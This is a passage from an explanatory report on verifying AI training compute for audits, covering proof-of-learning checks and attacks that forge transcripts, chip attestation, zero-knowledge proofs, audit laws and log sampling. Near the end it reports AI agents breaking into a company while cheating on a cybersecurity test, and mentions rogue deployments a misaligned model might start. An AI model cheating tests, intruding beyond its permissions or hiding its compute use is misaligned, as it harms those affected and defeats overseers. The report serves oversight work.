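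Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to one run, so an international inspectorate would have to treat all the world's chips as a single stock. For ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes a complete register of chips and their owners, which does not exist.

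### Re-running parts of the training

An inspector could check a transcript by repeating the whole run, but that would take as much compute as the original training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs less compute, designed to let a company show that a stolen model is its own. During training, the company saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks some pairs of neighboring checkpoints, repeats the training steps from the earlier one and compares the result with the later one.

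The two results never match exactly, because small differences in how GPUs and their software carry out the arithmetic add up and repeated runs drift apart. Jia and colleagues therefore accept a segment if the distance between the two sets of weights is below a tolerance. Shorter segments drift less, so the tolerance can be stricter. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020), an earlier proposal, instead treats the outcome of training as fully determined by the recorded data and settings.

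That tolerance is also a weakness. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) produced false records that passed the check with a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. They found that training noise is too poorly understood to set the best tolerance. The original shortcut of checking the segments with the largest weight changes also let an attacker influence which segments the verifier checked. Fang and colleagues conclude that a provably secure version would require advances in the theory of deep learning.

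False transcripts are even harder to guard against in an audit than in a case of model theft. Someone who steals a model does not know how its owner trained it and wants to use less compute than honest training would take. A developer under audit can work from the true transcript and, Shavit notes, may be willing to use more compute to forge a false one than the original run took.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a cheaper test. A model makes smaller errors on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen. For each piece of training text, they calculate

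memorization = average error on unseen text − error on this text.

In an honest transcript, this value jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the text, while a made-up checkpoint lacks the jump. The test does not repeat any training, and checking 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the original training compute.

Choi and colleagues also make the order of the data depend on a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one item reorders all the data, so a developer cannot easily design a false dataset that leads to the same weights.

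These methods were tested on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, with up to one billion parameters. The tests exposed transcripts that joined two different runs or included invented checkpoints, and showed when a developer had trained on less data than it claimed.

A developer that wanted to understate its compute would instead train on extra data it did not declare. The memorization test cannot detect this because the inspector does not have the hidden data. Choi and colleagues enlarged a single segment either by 50% with web text or by 5% with computer code. The weights changed by a suspicious amount in that segment, and re-running it confirmed that the transcript was incomplete. The method would still miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

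That gap is serious for someone looking for a few copyrighted books or a hidden flaw in the model, but less so for a compute audit. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments of equal length and the developer has hidden extra training in 50 of them. Re-running 45 randomly chosen segments would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If the developer had altered only three segments, the chance would be about 13%, but 50% more training in each of those three would raise the run's compute by only 0.15%.

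Re-running even part of a large model's training takes a lot of compute. Repeating 45 of the 1,000 segments in a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would occupy the hypothetical developer's 1,000 chips for 13 days. If the developer saved ten times as many checkpoints, each segment would be a tenth as long, and repeating 45 of them would take about a day. But at one terabyte per checkpoint, the developer would have to store 10,000 terabytes instead of 1,000.

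The experiments were also much smaller than the training runs of current models. Training the GPT-2 model took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1.5 million times less than the run in the sampling example. Choi and colleagues found that the memorization signal grew stronger in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training.

The most important gap is reinforcement learning. The model produces its own data during training, so the developer cannot fix the data and its order in advance, and the defense against false datasets does not apply. Both the EU and California count reinforcement learning towards a model's compute, so these methods may be unable to check part of a regulated total.

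### Obstacles on the chip

Different training programs put the weights in different parts of a chip's memory, so the firmware needs their location. Shavit suggests recording the region that the developer identifies, along with a copy of the program, so that someone can later check whether that region held the weights. The alternative is to run only programs that a trusted server has approved, which would give the inspector more control over the developer's daily work.

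The chips also run other work, such as climate modeling, that leaves no weights in memory. In 2023 Shavit saw no simple way to tell training from other work and accepted that some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring, so the inspector could draw conclusions only about the rest. Rahman, Tajdari and others have since built classifiers that could narrow this gap. Inference is an easier case because the weights stay the same and should match a finished model.

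Snapshots slow training because the other chips in a run may have to wait while one chip saves its shard. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days, a run on 16,384 chips, like Meta's largest for Llama 3, would pause about 1,640 times a day. If each pause lasted one second, the run would lose 1.9% of its time.

Many chips already in use lack the security features that would stop an owner from replacing the firmware, so any large group of them could be used to train models undetected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to address this without changing the chips. An inspector would re-run samples of the declared work and use power meters and similar sensors to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing the site appears to have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes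 similar accounting in chip-hours, with a register of the workloads in each data center.

Either method would catch a developer who supplied a perfect transcript of one run but omitted another at the same site. The transcript alone would not reveal the omission. If the declared transcripts accounted for only 300,000 of the invented developer's 520,000 chip-hours of training and experiments, the auditor would know to ask about the other 220,000.

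Most of Shavit's scheme has not been built. Researchers have written software for checking transcripts and have tested attacks on it, but only with small models. In 2025, *Training compute thresholds* stated that the technology for the full scheme was not yet available. Baker and colleagues reported that July that many verification technologies still had to be built or seriously tested. One open problem they list is how to detect code and data that a developer has designed to fool partial re-running. The firmware has at least a partial precedent, because Nvidia has used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some consumer chips.

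### Estimating a run's size without seeing its code

An auditor who only needs to know how large a run was might not need a transcript. In 2026, a researcher tried to estimate the FLOP of training runs without access to the code, using hardware readings of power draw, memory activity and traffic between chips. The runs used two Nvidia V100s, an older data-center chip, joined by a fast link.

The researcher trained small language models in 88 configurations on random tokens and calculated the true FLOP from the sizes of the matrices the program multiplied. The basic estimator starts with the energy the chips used above their idle level, subtracts the energy for moving data and other overheads, and divides the rest by the energy each operation takes. The researcher fitted it to two-thirds of the configurations, tested it on the other third, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

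The median error was 15.1% with all three readings and 12.9% with power alone. A small neural network that used all the readings reduced the error to 10.4%.

These errors are smaller than the 30% margin the European Commission allows developers, but a median doesn't show how large the worst errors are. The experiment covered only 16-bit arithmetic and configurations that kept both chips busy at least 80% of the time. An auditor would need to recalibrate the method for each type of chip and number format, and test it on clusters thousands of times larger.

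Deliberately unusual training settings raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. At that error, a run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would appear to be 8.9 × 10²⁴, below the EU's higher threshold. The same person designed the estimator and the attacks on it, so an independent team might find attacks that cause larger errors. The result is consistent with the finding by Kimpson, Baker and Graham that power puts only a weak limit on hidden computing. The estimator learned from ordinary training runs, and its accuracy depends on the run under audit resembling them.

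The monitor counted one training run as four because the run paused briefly a few times. Like a scheduler's log, the estimator measures a stretch of activity. It cannot show that the next stretch continued from the same weights. An auditor could add up the stretches to get an upper bound on the run's total, or use the estimator to check the total in a transcript.

*Training compute thresholds* suggests another outside check, estimating a model's training compute from its test results. This is possible because larger runs tend to produce better models in a fairly predictable way. The developer doesn't have to reveal any secrets, but the estimate would be wrong for a distilled model. According to the same collection, even honest estimates from hardware and from a model's design can differ by a factor of two, so only a much larger gap is evidence of false reporting.

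### What a transcript exposes

The hashes from the chips reveal little. An inspector who receives them learns when each chip logged a snapshot. Once the developer has matched the hashes to transcripts, the inspector also learns which chips worked on each run. The inspector can then tell how many runs the developer had and how large they were, but not what the models learned.

Hashes of the training data need more care. Under Shavit's procedure, the developer would hand over a list with one hash for each item of data. An inspector could hash a particular news article and look for the result in the list, much as someone could guess usernames in a cluster trace. The length of the list would also indicate how much data the developer used. A hash tree, which both the 2020 proposal and Choi and colleagues mention, would reduce the exposure. It combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this with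 the results until one hash stands for the entire dataset. The developer could hand over that hash first and reveal individual items only when the inspector asks for them. Adding a secret random value to each item before hashing it would prevent guessing.

Checking the transcript is far more intrusive. To repeat even one segment, the inspector's computer needs the code, the data for that segment and two complete sets of weights. Anyone who copied the last checkpoint would have the finished model. Encryption alone does not solve this. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that the inspector would have to decrypt the weights to run the check.

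The data may also contain personal information about people who have no part in the audit. A developer that must keep its training data until an inspection may find it harder to delete someone's information on request.

Shavit's answer is a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides control and that has no connection to the outside world. The check would proceed in steps:

1. The developer gives the inspector only hashes of the transcript.
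2. The inspector chooses which segments to check.
3. The developer loads the real code, data and weights for those segments into the cluster.
4. The cluster confirms that they match the hashes.
5. It repeats the training and compares the result with the shard that the chip logged.
6. It reports only whether the transcript passed or failed.

The cluster would have no permanent storage, so it would not keep the developer's secrets after the check ended. The inspector has to be sure that the cluster computes correctly, and the developer has to be sure that it leaks nothing, so neither can simply supply the machines. Shavit suggests that a third party could run the cluster or that both sides could guard it together, and that each type of training chip may need its own cluster. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the cluster, but they are too slow for training runs of this size.

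No experiment has yet shown that this arrangement protects a developer's secrets. Choi and colleagues assumed that the inspector could see everything and would keep it safe, and left confidentiality to later work. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed building trusted clusters as an open problem.

A working cluster would also need limits on inspectors' queries. Shavit would let the inspector run further programs on the transcript, for example to measure the model's abilities or look for certain kinds of data. Even if each program returned only a yes or no, a long series of answers could reveal what the data contains. For a compute audit, the cluster needs to report only whether the transcript passed and how many FLOP the run took. The developer could also insist on reading the inspector's program before loading anything into the cluster.

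## Proving a fact about a workload without showing its code or data

Re-running part of the training in a trusted cluster checks a developer's account after the fact. With confidential computing, the chips keep the code and data encrypted during the original run and sign a report of the software they loaded, which an auditor can check remotely. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic alternative, don't rely on a chipmaker's honesty but take far more computing.

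### How a chip reports the software it loaded

Confidential computing is mainly a way to protect customers from the people who run the servers they rent. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe how it works for a virtual machine (a software-defined computer inside a physical server) on an Intel processor connected to an Nvidia H200:

1. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the provider's own software cannot read it. The GPU starts in a confidential mode that protects its memory, and the two chips encrypt the data they exchange.
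2. During start-up, the hardware hashes the firmware and system software. These hashes are called measurements.
3. The verifier, who could be a customer or an auditor, sends the GPU a random number. The GPU signs a report containing that number and its measurements, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The processor signs a separate report on the virtual machine.
4. The verifier traces the signatures back to Intel and Nvidia, checks that the GPU's certificates are still valid, and compares the measurements with reference values.
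5. If everything matches, the owner of the data releases the keys that decrypt it.

Producing and checking these reports is called remote attestation. The reports cover the GPU's firmware and the virtual machine's system software, but not necessarily the program that does the training. A cluster administrator may also be able to open a command line inside the virtual machine. Schambach and colleagues therefore also hash the training program and release the keys only to an approved one. The checks took about 1.2 seconds in total.

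Their test skipped part of step 4. Intel's software could not verify the signature from their pre-production server, and the verification software did not recognize all of the H200's measurements. An audit record should list which measurements the verifier compared, because "passed" alone could hide gaps like these.

### Three kinds of claim

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three tasks that signed reports could help with. Compute accounting measures how much work the chips did. Workload classification identifies the kind of work, such as pre-training or deployment. Detailed workload verification establishes facts about the model or its data, such as that the developer avoided a certain dataset or ran a safety test.

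For compute accounting, O'Gara and colleagues propose an on-chip meter that records clock cycles or another sign of activity and signs its readings. The auditor would not need to see or approve any code, but the readings alone cannot show where one training run ends and another begins. More detailed verification needs a program that examines the code or data inside the protected memory, and someone has to check that program.

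Current GPUs lack a tamper-evident meter of this kind, as Monfared and colleagues pointed out. Nvidia's detailed profiling tools might serve as a substitute, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that they switch off automatically in confidential mode to prevent leaks. For now, a count of FLOP would have to come from the training software.

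### Following a claim about one run

The invented developer from the first section can use its bill alone to show that its run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's higher threshold, provided the run used no other chips.

Suppose a larger developer rents 20,000 of the same chips for 60 days. They could do up to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the bill cannot settle the question. The developer uses 3,000 of them to train a model with 50 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes

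6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion = 6.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

It wants to prove that this run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP without revealing the number of parameters or tokens. Chip-hours alone can't prove this, because 3,000 chips running at their peak rate could have done 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

With attestation, the developer could build a counter into the training program that adds six operations per parameter for each token at every update. An independent reviewer reads the program, compiles it and gives the auditor its hash. The developer then starts the program on 375 servers with eight chips each, and the auditor checks every server's report. At the end, the program uses a key that never leaves the protected memory to sign a statement containing the answer, "below 10²⁵", and a hash of the finished weights.

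| What the auditor learns | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|
| The chips are genuine and in confidential mode | Intel, Nvidia and the chips' resistance to tampering |
| The approved program ran on them | The software that measured the program |
| The program counted fewer than 10²⁵ FLOP | The reviewer who checked the counter |
| The count belongs to these weights | The reviewer's finding that the program accepts no trained weights or updates from outside |

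The hash of the weights links the total to a model. If the developer trained the weights further on other chips, the released model would no longer match the hash. To keep the count correct after a crash, the program could save the running total in the same signed file as each checkpoint. A developer who restored an older total would then also restore the older weights.

The auditor would still learn roughly how large the run was. The reports show that 3,000 chips ran for 60 days, which at 30 to 50% utilization is between 4.7 × 10²⁴ and 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the system that Schambach and colleagues built, a separate service, which also runs in protected memory, checks the reports. A similar service could check all 375 servers and send the auditor a single statement that leaves out the number of chips.

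The signed statement also leaves out compute that the EU would count. If another model wrote some of the training text, the training program has no record of the FLOP used to write it. The jobs that generated the text would need their own counters.

The statement also doesn't cover the other 17,000 chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could report selectively unless the auditor knows which chips were in the cluster. They suggest that chips could encrypt their connections and exchange data only with chips whose identity they had verified. Even then, a few compromised chips could pass training updates between clusters that were supposed to be separate. Proving that one model took fewer than 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore much easier than proving that a developer trained no model above that limit.

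### Why attestation needs a code review

An approved program can still do something its users do not expect. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates this with a model of Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for requests that need more computing than a phone can provide. Before an Apple device sends data, it checks the server's attestation and confirms that the server's software is in a public log of approved releases.

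Husain and Nguyen wrote two image-processing programs and put both in a simulated log. Both programs passed the checks and returned identical images for 27 photographs, but the second also kept about 48 KB of data per photograph, enough to rebuild a small copy of it almost exactly. When they removed the second program from the log, the client rejected it, so the checks were working as designed. The experiment did not use Apple's servers, and Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple keeps such data.

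The same problem could affect the FLOP counter. A program that counted only every other update would have a valid hash but would report a run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 6.0 × 10²⁴.

The usual answer is to let outsiders inspect the program. Apple publishes the software that runs on its servers and provides a research environment for testing it. But Husain and Nguyen cite earlier work that found outsiders cannot confirm that the published source code matches the shipped programs, because compiling the code does not reproduce them exactly. Apple may also publish some programs up to 90 days late, and with a 90-day delay the 60-day training run would be over before anyone could inspect its counter.

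Few developers would publish their training code, but they could give it to a reviewer bound to secrecy, as in the example. The reviewer would have to compile the program personally, since reading source code doesn't prove that a file someone else compiled came from that code. Every later change would alter the hash and need a new approval, which could delay a developer trying to fix a fault during a run.

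A smaller program would be easier to review. The developer could put the counter in a separate layer beneath the training code, where it would record the size of every matrix multiplication sent to the chips. The reviewer would approve that layer once, and the developer could then change the code above it freely. But the layer would have to block any calculation that would otherwise bypass it, including the custom routines that developers write to make training faster.

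Even after a perfect review, the verifier still has to trust the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptography's uses in AI, describes trusted hardware as efficient but suitable only where the verifier can make some assumptions about the party operating it. In an audit, that party may be the developer under investigation, which owns the machines and could spend heavily on opening them. If it extracted a chip's signing key, it could forge that chip's reports. Using chips in a data center that the developer does not control would reduce this risk, unless the data center's provider helped the developer.

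Asad and Grunseid could still read power draw and overall utilization in confidential mode. An auditor could therefore keep using slow hardware readings or a meter on the building, but someone with a fast probe on the power cables might also learn about the model's design.

### Overheads and a deployed service

Asad and Grunseid measured how much confidential mode slows a server with eight Nvidia B200s by running the same work with it on and off. Training two models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters was 10 to 13% slower with it on. Encrypting the data that the chips exchanged caused the entire slowdown. At that rate, the 60-day run in the example would take about a week longer.

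They did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to handle in confidential mode. A run on 375 servers would depend heavily on that traffic, so its overhead could be well above 13%.

Results for inference vary more:

| Test | Chips | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured software | B200 | About 1 to 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, poorly suited software or workloads | B200 | 30 to 40% |
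| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 35 to 63% |

Most of the slowdown comes from sending data and instructions to the chip, since calculation on the chip runs at almost full speed. Schambach and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown when they processed more requests together, because each transfer then served more requests. Asad and Grunseid recovered most of the lost speed by changing the serving software. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in showing a small slowdown, so an independent team should repeat the measurements before a standard relies on them.

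Apple's Private Cloud Compute shows that a company can offer attested inference to the public. In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the service to Google's data centers, using Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs in confidential mode. Using hardware from several companies makes it harder for one of them to break the protection alone, but users must also trust more companies.

Wider adoption of confidential computing is still a goal. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts. The group ranked its use for model weights, code and data as the fourth most important AI security priority.

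### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In principle, a developer could prove that it ran a training step correctly while keeping its weights and data secret, and the auditor would not have to trust the chips.

To build such a proof, the developer writes the calculation as a large set of equations in whole numbers and commits to the weights with a short fingerprint. The auditor, or a formula used in the auditor's place, then generates random challenges. If any equation is false, the developer's answers will almost certainly fail the check.

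The method suits neural networks because they mostly multiply matrices, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck verifies a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds, so checking about a million terms takes 20 rounds. This keeps the auditor's work small, but the developer has to process every term.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the leading systems. The largest training proofs it lists come from VeriLoRA, which handles language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. VeriLoRA covers only low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes another system for the same kind of training. An older system, Kaizen, proves complete training steps, but only for a much smaller image network.

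| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10 million | 882 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One low-rank fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One low-rank fine-tuning step | Not reported | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 seconds |

Generating a VeriLoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step it covers. If full training had the same overhead, proving the hypothetical developer's 17-day run on the same 1,000 chips would take about 46 years. It would probably take longer, because full training updates every weight.

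Memory is also a constraint, since the proof must account for every intermediate value in the calculation. One step for a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 2.9 TB in total, and it fits on an 80 GB chip only because the system works through one layer at a time. Xia and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter model was too large for a 40 GB chip.

Proofs take much longer to produce than to check. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* combines the proofs of many steps into a 4.1 MB file that a laptop can verify in 0.18 seconds. Combining the proofs of 10,000 steps takes about nine minutes on four GPUs, but producing those proofs one after another, at 17 to 31 seconds each, would take two to four days.

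A complete chain of such proofs could establish how much compute a run used, because the number of steps, tokens and parameters gives the FLOP. But the auditor usually has to know the model's architecture to check the equations, so the developer would reveal more of its design than in the attestation example, where the auditor saw only a hash and an answer. This method also needs expert review to confirm that the equations describe the right training procedure.

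The proof may also not match the original arithmetic exactly. The systems that Xia and colleagues measured convert a model's numbers to whole numbers or a similar format, while developers normally train with floating-point numbers. According to Allen and colleagues, such conversions harm training more than inference, and training also needs far more computing and memory.

### Proving a model's score instead

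*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the work of proving every step by proving only how well the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses some text, so the developer cannot tune the model to that text. The developer then proves the model's score on it.

For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof takes 131 seconds, and the initial commitment takes about another half hour. Liang and colleagues calculated the proof time by adding up the times of operations they measured separately on artificial data, so a complete proof might take longer.

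The compute needed to prove a model's score doesn't depend on how long the model trained. This makes the method practical, but it also means the proof doesn't show how much compute training used. An auditor could at most estimate that from the score, which doesn't work for distilled models.

Proofs of inference are more advanced, and could help an auditor confirm that chips declared for inference ran the declared model. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes about 13 minutes to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model. They also list a company's claim that it proved 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100, but the claim comes from a blog post that wasn't peer reviewed.

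*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reduces proving time to milliseconds by checking only a random sample of the calculation. The method relies on statistical differences between models, so it offers weaker evidence than a full proof. That evidence may be enough to detect a developer that declares one model and serves a very different one.

### What developers can prove at frontier scale

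Frontier developers may use more than 100,000 chips to train a model, according to O'Gara and colleagues, while the training tests by Asad and Grunseid used eight. Developers can already prove some facts about each server, but not yet everything an auditor might ask about a whole run:

| Claim | Current position |
|---|---|
| This server has genuine chips and loaded approved software | Provable on current confidential-computing hardware |
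| An approved program handled this request | Apple offers this to its users |
| This model's training took fewer than 10²⁵ FLOP | The parts exist, but the complete scheme is a proposal |
| The developer trained no other model above 10²⁵ FLOP | A proposal that also needs a full inventory of chips |
| Every step of a full training run was correct, by zero-knowledge proof | Far too slow |

The claim about one model's training compute is the closest to practical use. A developer could test it on a run spanning a few dozen servers and have an outside reviewer check the counter. The test would provide the missing measurement of overhead between servers and show how often changes to the training code required a new review.

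## What an audit standard could require

An auditor can use these methods only where a law or contract gives access to the records. Several new audit duties appeared in 2026, but most let the auditor and the audited company choose the evidence.

### Audit duties as they stand

Of the current rules, only the EU's require a compute figure. A developer that expects a model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission and include an estimate of the model's total compute, but need not list the jobs. The Commission has had the power to enforce this duty since August 2026.

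In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. From January 2028, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed a safety framework and made the other disclosures the act requires.

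The Illinois act uses compute only to define a frontier model, counting training compute much as California's SB 53 does. It does not require developers to keep compute records. A developer that puts its largest model's training compute at 9 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls outside the audit duty, and no auditor checks the figure. The penalty for skipping a required audit is at most $1 million for a first violation, while Heim and Egan estimated that a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $350 million.

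Once the audit duty applies, the auditor could still ask for compute records, because the act grants access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. For example, the safety framework has to address the risks of using models inside the company, and chip-hours would show the extent of that use.

California has regulated the auditors instead. *AB 1405* (2026), reproduced by CalMatters, requires anyone who audits an AI system's internal controls for compliance with state law to register with a state agency from 2029. The law does not mention compute records, but registered auditors must follow widely recognized industry standards where suitable ones exist, so a published standard for compute records would carry legal weight in California. CIO Dive reports that a companion law, SB 813, sets out how verification organizations can assess AI systems against state law.

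President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and give a board committee oversight. As worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the four commitments cover what models can do and how they behave, and none mentions compute. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, but they promised to meet regularly to set standards. They could agree on compute records at those meetings.

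Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and talk to staff. This would probably include access to job logs, but as of October Anthropic had not settled the terms. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged.

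### Which records answer which question

An auditor checking whether a model passed a legal compute threshold needs the total compute used to train the model and any earlier weights that went into it. A bill is enough if it shows that the customer rented too few chips to reach the threshold. Otherwise the auditor needs a compute figure for each training run, and job records help only if someone has linked the jobs to the runs.

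A search for undeclared training has to account for all the chips, including those the developer says were serving users or idle. The same accounting could expose other undeclared work, such as a "rogue deployment" that a misaligned model might start inside an AI company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, lists this danger in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) but makes no proposal there about compute records. Such records could reveal a large rogue deployment, but a small one would be hard to find. Eight chips running for 30 days use 5,760 chip-hours, or 0.8% of the invented developer's total.

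The third question is how much compute went to a stated purpose, such as safety research. Suppose the invented developer spent 60,000 of its 100,000 experiment hours on safety. That is 60% of its experiment hours, 12% of its training and experiment hours combined, or 8% of all the hours it rented. A company could truthfully publish any of these figures, so a standard has to specify the denominator. It also has to define the purpose, because safety work and ordinary product work can overlap. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and its first embedded evaluator, Accenture, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. If part of that money buys compute, anyone checking the investment would need both definitions. The auditor could then work from totals by project and check a sample of the labels.

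After an incident, investigators need job records rather than totals, because they have to find the particular job, the agent or person that started it, and whoever was responsible for that agent. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI models, helped document the attack. According to Tom's Guide, its proposed approach to such cases includes reading the agents' transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions. Job records cannot replace any of that, but they can show which transcripts to read. The records have to exist before the incident, because Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have reason to believe it happened.

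The threshold question could become less important. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed that regulators eventually replace compute thresholds with capability tests, because dangerous models will probably need less compute over time. Compute records would still help with the other three questions.

### Reconciling the chip-hours

Reconciliation compares the chip-hours a developer had, taken from its provider's bill, with the chip-hours its own records account for. False records would have to match the bill, which the developer does not control. If the developer owns the chips, an inventory of them has to replace the bill.

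Suppose an auditor checks the invented developer's month and can verify most of it:

| Declared use | Chip-hours declared | Chip-hours verified |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Experiments | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Serving | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Idle | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 720,000 | 700,000 |

The records leave 20,000 chip-hours unexplained, half of them experiments with missing logs and half supposedly idle time without readings to confirm it. At the chips' peak rate, the most that anyone could have computed in those hours is

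20,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ = 7.2 × 10²² FLOP.

The month's missing hours provide too little compute to hide a run of 10²³ FLOP, the EU's lower threshold. The auditor can conclude this without knowing what happened in those hours or assuming anything about utilization.

The conclusion depends on which peak rate is used. At the H800's faster 8-bit rate, about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same 20,000 hours could allow 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, just enough for the hidden run. A standard should therefore require using the highest rate the chip supports, whatever number format the developer says it used.

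The auditor also has to carry unexplained hours forward from month to month. If the developer left 20,000 hours unexplained in each of two months, the combined gap would allow 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP at the original rate. After a year, it would allow 8.6 × 10²³. That would still be less than a tenth of the EU's higher threshold of 10²⁵, so a method that is barely precise enough for a threshold of 10²³ is more than precise enough for 10²⁵.

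A standard should limit unexplained compute in FLOP rather than require every developer to explain the same percentage of its chip-hours, because the same percentage would allow a larger hidden run at a larger developer. In the example, verified records explain about 97% of the hours. The larger developer in the previous section rented 20,000 chips for 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours. The same proportion of unexplained time there would be about 800,000 chip-hours, enough for 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To rule out a hidden run of 10²³ FLOP, each developer could leave fewer than 27,800 chip-hours unexplained, assuming a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip. That is 3.9% of the smaller developer's hours but only 0.1% of the larger one's, which might be unachievable. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the larger developer could leave up to 9.6% unexplained.

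All of this assumes that "verified" means more than "logged", since a log can account for all of a job's hours even when the job's label is false. The auditor can compare serving hours with the number of tokens served, and idle hours with power readings. Idle time deserves particular attention because it has no job record to examine.

### Sampling the jobs

An auditor can't examine every job closely, but a random sample can show whether false labels are common. Suppose 5% of the jobs in a log have a fault, such as a training job labelled as serving. One job picked at random has a 95% chance of being sound, and *n* jobs are all sound with probability 0.95ⁿ. For 59 jobs,

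0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049.

If 5% of jobs are faulty, a random sample of 59 has just over a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The required sample size is the same whether the log lists 10,000 jobs or a million. If the auditor finds no faults in the sample, a fault rate of 5% or more is unlikely, though rarer faults may well remain.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognize every faulty job they examine. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught only 43% of cases that used the hardest disguise. If an auditor's check caught faulty jobs at the same rate, the auditor would have to sample 138 jobs instead of 59.

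Sampling jobs with equal probability is a poor way to look for a large training run. If the invented developer's log lists 10,000 jobs, a random sample of 59 has less than a 2% chance of including any of the three jobs that made up the main run, which used 400,000 of the log's 670,000 chip-hours. The sample would consist almost entirely of small experiments whose labels barely affect the compute total.

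A better method is to pick chip-hours at random and examine the job each one belongs to. A job of 10,000 chip-hours is then a thousand times more likely to be picked than a job of 10. Financial auditors similarly sample by the dollar so that they pick large invoices more often. The method also works when a developer splits a run into hundreds of small jobs, because the run uses the same number of chip-hours however the developer divides it. Inspecting only the jobs above a certain size would miss these small jobs.

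The number of draws depends on how much of the log the hidden run takes up. These figures give a 95% chance of drawing at least one of its hours, assuming that it ran at the peak rate of 10¹⁵ and so used as few hours as possible:

| Log | Hidden run | Share of chip-hours | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented developer, 670,000 chip-hours | 10²³ FLOP | 4.1% | 71 |
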